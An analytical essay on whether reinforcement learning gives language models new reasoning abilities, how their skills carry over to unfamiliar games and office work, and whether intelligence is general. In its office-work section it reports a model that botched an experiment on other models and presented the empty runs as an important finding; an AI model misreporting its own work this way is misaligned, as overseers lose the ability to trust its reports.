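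Suppose a model starts a problem with approach A 60% of the time and approach B 40% of the time. Approach A leads to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 10%, while B always leads to the same answer. If we raise the probabilities of these seven outcomes to the fourth power and rescale them to sum to 1, the model gives B's answer 98% of the time. Lowering a model's "temperature", the usual way to make it less random, sharpens each choice of token separately. At the equivalent temperature, the model would start with A more often than before, and B's answer would appear only 16% of the time.

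If correct reasoning tends to have high probability as a whole sequence, power sampling produces it more often. This requires extra computation for every answer, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. Reward training could be an amortized form of the same process, in which computation done once, during training, makes good answers more probable.

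Power sampling doesn't always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and standard sampling both scored 10.0%. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and standard sampling 9.6%, but choosing the most probable token each time scored 13.3%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses that never reached an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. On problems this hard, a small model's most probable answers may be wrong.

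### Longer training and more attempts

A few hundred training steps may be too few for a model to learn much that is new. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. Techniques to keep training stable included periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far the policy can drift. Performance improved by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

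Greater reliability alone could produce gains like these, so they don't show whether the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve at all. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* makes the stronger claim that prolonged training expanded the range of problems models could solve. But NVIDIA also found that the gains faded after thousands of steps and performance sometimes fell.

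NVIDIA's next method increases the number of attempts, which makes sense given how GRPO learns. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of including at least one success, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also describes a longer run, in which the researchers restarted training after it seemed to have stopped helping and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, which should exclude most gains from better formatting. The researchers concluded that short training mostly brings out existing ability and that longer training can add a modest amount of real reasoning skill.

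*Select and Improve* (2026) separates these effects in a controlled experiment. Researchers taught some models to reason forward from the start of a problem, some to reason backward from the end, and some to use either strategy at random. Reward training helped the single-strategy models extend their strategy from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine. But it didn't teach them the other strategy, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward models. The models that knew both strategies did better because reward training taught them to choose the right one.

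### Agents that can search for information

Repeating a single-step attempt may never solve a task that requires several steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent might have to look up the director's name first. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured success while limiting both the number of attempts (k) and the number of rounds of interaction with a search tool in each attempt (T).

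They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions and tested it on three types of question, with 100 of each. "Bridge" questions, like the one about the director, need two searches in sequence. "Comparison" questions need two independent searches. The third type was maths questions, which the model answered without the search tool. Each search covered only ten paragraphs.

With one attempt at the bridge questions, the base model scored 36.3% and the reward-trained model scored 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the reward-trained model solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. This reverses the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

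The evidence for this is thin. The trained model gained five bridge questions, which need searches in sequence, and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also argue that the expansion is specific to bridge questions, but the comparison questions had the same five-to-one split. Combining both types gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The effect may be real, but there is little reason to think it is limited to bridge questions.

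Zhai and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. This copy solved only 73 bridge questions. It missed nine that the reward-trained model solved, and solved only one that the reward-trained model missed. Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the reward-trained one.

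The trained agent and the base model both stopped benefiting from more searches after about two rounds, so reward training did not teach the agent to make longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues, who argue that the training produced new abilities, think it shifted probability towards strategies the base model already had and mostly improved how the agent used the information it found. Others cite the same shift as evidence that reinforcement learning does not produce new abilities.

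### A little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to solve the zero-reward problem by training a model on solutions to problems slightly too hard for it. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times, chose 20 to 43 that it solved rarely or never, and trained it on a teacher model's written solutions to them. They then used ordinary GRPO on a suitable range of problems, and repeated the process three times.

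Researchers tested five models on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. With 256 attempts per problem, curriculum training raised average scores by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered them by 0.5 points. Across the five sets of tests, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

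We can't tell how much of the gain came from reward training, because Cai and colleagues did not test models that received only the teacher's solutions. The teacher wrote few examples, but it supplied exactly the information that the model's own attempts lacked. Also, a problem that a model fails 256 times may not be far beyond its ability. The model could still have up to about a 1.2% chance of success per attempt, which would give a group of eight attempts about a 9% chance of including at least one success.

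Some of the reported scores also need checking. The paper gives one model's single-attempt score on MATH-500 as 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another, which lists 63.9% as the score with two attempts. One of the base models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. These scores are surprisingly low, and the test settings may have cut off long answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

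The average for ordinary reward training also includes a large exception. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% with 256 attempts, slightly more than the curriculum did. It lowered the Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The effect of the same training can therefore depend heavily on the starting model.

### Predicting what training can achieve

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to predict the effect of reward training by measuring how often the base model already produces complete solutions and how well it can perform each of the separate skills a solution needs. Qu calls these skills primitives.

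Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

Qu taught three small models different combinations of skills, then gave them all the same reward training. The table shows their success rates on a single attempt before and after the reward training. The later figures are averages over three runs.

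| Taught beforehand | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

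The two Qwen models could perform operations F and G almost perfectly, but they never combined them successfully in the test before training, and reward training did not help. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough to change this.

Gemma also had no successes in the test before training, which makes it seem like an exception, but Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for training to build on.

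Reward training also increased the share of problems that some models could solve given many attempts. For the Qwen2.5 model that had learned both operations and seen 300 mixed examples, the share of test problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 53% to 97%. Yue and colleagues may have seen little such growth because their base models could already solve most of the problems that training could have taught them to solve.

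Qu concedes that testing the skills separately may not improve the prediction once we know how often the model produces complete solutions. For example, the models that learned F and saw 300 mixed examples scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence, and then improved. The experiment also used tiny models and an artificial task whose skills Qu could list exactly. A proof or a business plan can be broken down in many ways, and we may not know which skills it needs.

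Evidence from ordinary reasoning problems supports the same conclusion. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that models gained more from reward training on maths and logic if they had first learned from examples of varied, useful reasoning patterns.

### When does a rare success count as an ability?

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Under this definition, then, every model can already solve any problem whose answer it could write down, and no training could add an ability.

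Yue and colleagues avoid this by considering only practical numbers of attempts. They point out that random typing would produce a particular 200-token answer about once in 30,000²⁰⁰ attempts, far less often than once in 10,000. They think reward training might find a solution that appears once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but is extremely unlikely to find one that appears once in 10 billion. Gemma's results fit this estimate.

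That is a sensible test of what training can reach but a poor test of what a model can do. The driver who tosses a coin at every junction reaches the airport about once in 1,024 trips, but nobody would say the driver knows the way. A driver who learns the route from those rare successes has gained an ability in the ordinary sense, even though it was always possible to take that route by chance.

We can measure the gain in bits, with the base model as the baseline. In the training run that Yue and colleagues followed, success on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, a gain of about 2 bits. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before reward training and succeeded 48% of the time afterwards, a gain of at least 10 bits. Describing both results as "bringing out an old ability" would hide how much larger the second gain is.

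If the baseline is random typing, almost all the credit goes to pretraining. Producing a particular 200-token answer then takes nearly 3,000 bits of optimization, and if the base model writes that answer once in 1,000 attempts, reward training can add only the last 10. But many of the other bits are needed just to write sensible sentences. On this baseline, the middle claim, that most of an agent's optimization power comes from its prior, is true of almost any language model, so it is much less informative.

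Making a model more reliable can also let it complete longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Someone who tested the steps separately would find that the base model could do each one within a few attempts, and would conclude that training had added nothing new.

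## How well do capabilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Moving an agent to an unfamiliar environment, without the structure it is used to, should show how much it relies on its prior. Its performance should fall if its competence comes mainly from being fitted to its usual environment, and hold up if its competence comes mainly from a general ability to search.

Neither view predicts that capabilities will carry over fully or not at all. A driver with a map still takes longer in a strange city because the useful shortcuts are different. A driver who relies on habits learned at home can still use some of them there, such as stopping at red lights. So it matters how far performance falls, what we have to remove to make it fall, and how quickly the agent recovers.

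### Priors in small networks and in people

The relationship between training and prior is clearest in agents so simple that we can calculate the ideal behaviour. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. Every 20 steps, the network faced a new case drawn at random from a known distribution. In one prediction task, it watched tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted the next toss. In the gambling tasks, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, so it had to balance trying both against sticking with the one that looked better.

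The trained networks behaved almost exactly like an ideal Bayesian reasoner whose prior was the training distribution. They also worked in a similar way internally. For a coin, a Bayesian reasoner needs only the number of heads and tails so far, and the researchers could translate the networks' internal states into these counts with little loss. Translating the counts back into internal states was less accurate, probably because the networks also stored unnecessary details such as the order of the tosses.

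These networks worked out each coin's bias from its tosses rather than repeating stored answers. But their estimates also depended on which coins they had trained on. If every bias is equally common, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Another task used coins that mostly land tails, for which the ideal estimate is (h + 1)/(n + 6). Suppose we apply both formulas to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

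| Tosses seen | Estimate if all biases were equally common | Estimate if most coins favoured tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 | 80% | 44% |
| 18 heads in 20 | 86% | 73% |
| 180 heads in 200 | 90% | 88% |

Given enough evidence, an ideal reasoner therefore recovers from a wrong prior, but a trained network might not. In the tails-heavy distribution, only about one coin in 3,000 lands heads more than 80% of the time, so a network trained on it would have trained on few such coins. Mikulik and colleagues ran some networks for 30 steps instead of 20, and those networks still did well, but the researchers did not test any network on a distribution other than the one it was trained on.

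People bring a much richer prior to a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured its value by redrawing a game to remove familiar cues. Players had to carry a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but weren't told the goal. The researchers recruited 120 new players for each version and kept the layout and shortest solution the same in every version.

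| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
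| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players a good deal. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. More general expectations helped even more, such as the expectation that anything standing out from its background is worth investigating. Sideways gravity and reversed controls slowed players less, raising the average time to about three minutes.

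To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with no knowledge of the world on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or how they could be used made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

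An elevenfold increase in playing time is strong evidence that people rely on their priors. The true increase may be larger, because many players gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep people playing. Yet people still needed far fewer inputs than the artificial agent. In another of the experiments, players made about 3,000 inputs a minute, so 20 minutes would be around 60,000 inputs. The artificial agent needed about 4 million to solve a smaller game. People's remaining advantage could come partly from a general skill at exploring and partly from priors that the researchers left in place, including gravity, the controls and the expectation that a game has a goal.

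A strong prior can also do harm. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found rewards hidden in the empty space and earned almost four times as much as the people did. AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails in a similar way because it never tries the actions that would show its prior is wrong.

### Games without instructions

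ARC-AGI-3 gives AI systems a problem like the one Dubey and colleagues gave people. It consists of original turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must discover by acting. ARC Prize, the organization that runs it, based the series on François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The games are meant to require only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object. Such general expectations helped people most in the 2018 experiment, so the test removes specialized knowledge but leaves much of the useful prior intact.

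People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but leading models scored almost nothing soon after the test came out in March 2026. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* lists 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

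The score depends on whether an agent finishes and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the better setup and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison favors people because it leaves out those who didn't finish. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally set by the second-best player, which made scores depend on one person's luck. Switching to the median makes scores from different months harder to compare, but it can't account for a rise from under 1% to nearly 100%.

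This is strong evidence against the expectation that AI systems would fail whenever a task was new. ARC Prize itself had expected models to need many more actions than people, even once they could solve the games.

In the standard setup, the model keeps from one move to the next only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and condenses long histories to save space.

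| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra could build on its earlier work, thinking for longer before each move made little difference, so its success probably didn't depend on long written deliberation. This doesn't rule out search, because an agent can also search by trying actions and seeing what happens, or by comparing plans without writing them down.

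Search is easier to see in a third setup, where Astra could run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what had happened. Astra built these search procedures during play, for a game it had to work out for itself. However, it may have learned how to write them in training, since route-finding programs are common in the text that language models learn from. Astra apparently brought a broad prior about how to search and used it to build a search for this game.

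Other developers had already combined models with explicit planning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 system called Tycho, which scored 100% on the public games. Tycho could write a program to simulate a game, test it for errors and use it to plan. But developers can study the public games while they design a system, so this score is weaker evidence of transfer than Astra's score on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

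Even unpublished games may resemble something in a model's training. A developer could make thousands of small games with hidden rules and reward a model for solving them. The model would then be well prepared for ARC-AGI-3 without having seen any of its games. To estimate how well Astra's ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks, we would have to know what it was trained on.

Slay the Spire, a computer card game, allows a partial check because its sequel appeared only in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report tests by the research group Epoch AI. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its runs in the original, which people have discussed online for years, and 35% in the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so much of Astra's improvement must come from the sequel being easier. Astra's odds of winning rose 2.6-fold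 and the top players' odds rose 3.4-fold, so any penalty for unfamiliarity can only be modest. However, the sequel has a lot in common with the original, so this tests only whether a prior carries over to a similar task.

### Familiar work without a clear test of success

The same models do less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, Epoch AI, including designing graphics, planning research and building interactive data tools. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It made one attempt at each task without help, and the researchers checked the result against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work.

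The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

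Unfamiliarity doesn't explain these failures well. Charts, reports and research plans are common in the writing that models learn from, while the ARC-AGI-3 games were designed to be new. If familiarity were all that mattered, models should have done better on the charts, reports and plans than on the games.

The tasks differ in how easily an agent can tell whether it is succeeding. A game responds to every action and registers when a level is finished, but nothing in a spreadsheet shows that a chart is too crowded. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at those requiring judgement. When one model ran an experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. In the November round, models often settled for their first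 attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Both views can explain this pattern. On the search view, a model that searches well will still choose badly if it can't judge the quality of its candidates. On the priors view, models have better habits for tasks where a program can check the answer, because those are mainly the tasks where developers can train them with rewards. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving a model reliable feedback on its charts. If its charts quickly reached the standard, poor judgement had been holding back an adequate search, but if they stayed bad, the model lacked useful candidates.

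An experiment on machine learning research suggests that models sometimes do poorly on unfamiliar tasks even when they can measure their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Testing a training method is slow and expensive, so the models could try far fewer ideas than an agent could in a game. The comparison was also with a single published success, and many human researchers trying to find such a method would fail too.

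AI agents are improving quickly at paid work, though from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks the share of freelance projects that agents complete at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The increase shows that some of the earlier failures weren't permanent, but not whether models got better at unfamiliar work in general or only at these types of project.

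### Do capabilities rise together?

Models that do well in one field mostly do well in others, as they should if they had one general ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 language models on 12 tests that included reasoning, factual knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores were positively correlated. A single general factor, which is one number per model calculated to predict its scores on all the tests as well as possible, accounted for much of the variation. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people's scores on intelligence tests.

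Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reached a compatible result in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. In a sample of about 100 models, three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and the most important of them reflected general capability. Within a family of similar models, that number rose steadily with training compute.

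Such correlations would be surprising if each skill improved at its own pace, but they could easily arise without any general ability to search. A model might learn ten skills from ten separate bodies of data, each of which helps with only one skill. If each new model trains on twice as much of everything, all ten scores will rise together and one factor will explain almost all the differences between models. Yet removing the chemistry data would leave the mathematics score unchanged. In their title, Ilić and Gignac ask whether their results indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement, meaning what models have learned from training.

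Performance also varies somewhat between fields within the overall trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, with separate versions for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. The top models are strong in both fields, but no single score would rank them correctly in each.

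A general factor also covers only the kinds of test that went into it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same, but the two were 17 percentage points apart on Epoch's own work. Benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to mark, so a factor based on them may be a poor guide to performance on work that is hard to mark.

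In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the research organization METR used nine benchmarks to compare the length of tasks that AI models can handle in different fields. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

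Horizons are much longer now, but the comparison still helps show how fields relate to one another. If two horizons both double every four months and one is 40 to 100 times shorter, it is about two years behind. The similar growth rates suggest a shared cause, such as more computation or better training methods, but the large gap in levels suggests that something specific to each field also matters. We might expect an agent with a fully general search ability to use a mouse about as well as it writes programs, unless it can't see the screen properly.

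Self-driving was an exception, with Tesla's system improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. That system is different from the language models, so its slow progress isn't evidence about whether a language model's abilities transfer to driving. But it does show that general progress in AI hasn't raised every capability at the same speed.

### Changing the training in one field

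Changing a model's training in one field and measuring the effect on its performance in another is a better test of whether abilities carry over than comparing finished models. If one finished model beats another in both fields, the cause could be a shared ability or more training data in each field, and the comparison can't show which.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. Among more than 20 openly available models with further training for reasoning, most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little in other fields. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B using only mathematics problems. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other reasoning tasks and kept their general abilities, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often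 got worse at tasks outside mathematics.

So the training method affected transfer even when the subject was the same. One possible explanation is that imitation trains a model to write like someone else, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already tends to produce and so disturbs less of what it knows. If so, some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in transfer comes from avoiding the damage that imitation does. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues found that imitation made their search agents' searches much less varied.

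In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested which fields benefit from reinforcement learning, using about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from another field. They gained little in logic, simulation or table reading without practice in that field. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes much more material on mathematics, programming and science than on the other three fields.

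This is some of the best evidence for the middle claim, that most of the optimization power in present agents comes from the prior. Reward training helped most where pretraining had already covered the material. If it had taught a general method of search, it should have helped with logic puzzles at least as much as with science questions, which depend more on knowledge. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A larger model may have learned enough about a rare subject in pretraining for reward training on other subjects to draw out that knowledge.

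In a more recent case, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

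The new model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the loss looks small in percentage points because the scores are near the top of the scale. The removal reduced the gain from about 4.3 doublings of the odds of success to about 3.1. That is a loss of about 27%, compared with 17% in percentage points, so the new model kept most of its improvement on either measure.

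That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each capability needs its own training data. An agent can apparently get better at attacking software by getting better at understanding software. But the predecessor is a weak comparison, since a new model usually differs in many ways at once. The filter may also have missed relevant material, and books on defending a system have to explain how attacks work. Moonshot removed one part of the model's prior and left related parts intact, much as Dubey and colleagues removed what players knew about objects but left gravity unchanged.

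What the result means for the strong claim depends on whether hacking is its own domain or part of programming. If it is its own domain, a good deal of ability carried over without the training data most specific to hacking. Otherwise, the model was still working in a domain where it had an enormous amount of training.

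## Is intelligence general, and what should forecasts assume?

When AI systems get better at programming, forecasters have to decide what this implies about their ability in law, medicine or running a chain of shops. That depends partly on whether intelligence is one general ability or a collection of specialized skills. Researchers disagree about this even for people, the usual example of general intelligence.

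### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, argued publicly in December 2025 about whether intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast, saying that people are highly specialized and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

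Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that in this respect brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and jumbo jets.

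In February, LeCun and three co-authors answered with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its time, memory and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better isn't particularly hard to write.

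They are right that time and memory matter. A computer that tries every possible program, shortest first, could also learn anything computable given unlimited time. At a billion programs a second, it would take about 37 years to try all the 60-bit programs and over 37,000 years to try all the 70-bit ones. Hassabis's kind of generality is therefore too easy to achieve to be much use in a forecast.

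The fact that a learner can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems doesn't help a forecaster much either. Nearly all possible functions are patternless, like most of the functions on 19 points, and nobody minds being unable to learn them. Someone who can learn chemistry, law and Portuguese is general in a way that matters in practice.

Both sides agree that people are very adaptable, and Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for adaptability instead of generality. Their target is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. Many people would call such a system general, so the disagreement is partly about the word. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters a great deal because it defines the field's goal.

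Beyond the question of wording, they argue that specialists will outperform generalists. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at some of them. They cite AlphaFold, which became very good at predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on that problem, and they doubt a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well.

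The energy argument works only if the tasks have little in common, since whatever several tasks share needs to be learned only once. A generalist can also run AlphaFold, as a biologist does, so it doesn't have to be better than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Learning speed is also central to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the tasks.

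Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or with practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good action, and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game without becoming better at learning a new one. A real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

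Chollet treats only some priors as an unfair advantage. Knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects don't suddenly vanish, gives a learner a head start that a fair test has to allow for. But priors about how to learn, such as assumptions about cause and effect, are part of intelligence. By this definition, some of what the priors view credits to an agent's prior is its intelligence. Chollet concedes that the boundary is fuzzy and that our inborn ability to navigate could fall on either side.

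Chollet agrees with LeCun that people are specialized, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. Someone who runs well will probably also swim and throw fairly well, so a set of fitness tests would reveal a general factor. Yet the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus, and our minds have similar limits. People can quickly find a route through a few points on a page that is close to the shortest, a task much like the navigation our ancestors had to do. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

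But evolution also favoured adaptability, so people can play the piano and solve equations, which their ancestors never needed to do. Chollet therefore treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks. A forecaster who accepts this would want to know how much practice went into a high score before using it to predict performance on new tasks.

### One algorithm or many

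*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* sets out two hypotheses about how a general intelligence could work. The compact hypothesis is that a single algorithm, which isn't just a bundle of narrower ones, can efficiently solve most kinds of real-world problem. The ensemble hypothesis is that no such algorithm exists, or that any that does is hopelessly slow, so a general intelligence has to combine many narrow skills. A system that learns to predict better in one domain should improve in many others if the compact hypothesis is true, but has to learn each domain separately if the ensemble hypothesis is true.

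The essay cites mixed evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave adults able to recognize objects but unable to tell faces apart, while a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares faces. At six months, babies can distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. A fully general ability to recognize faces shouldn't narrow like this. However, people who were born blind use the visual part of the brain to read braille or hear words, which suggests that the same tissue can learn very different skills.

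Specialized brain regions are therefore weaker evidence for the ensemble hypothesis than they seem, because one flexible learning process could have produced them all. The essay allows that an ensemble might generate new narrow skills whenever it needs them. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills. If such a module worked quickly in every domain, it would be the algorithm the compact hypothesis describes. The two hypotheses lead to different forecasts only if new skills take a long time to build or need a lot of data from their own domain.

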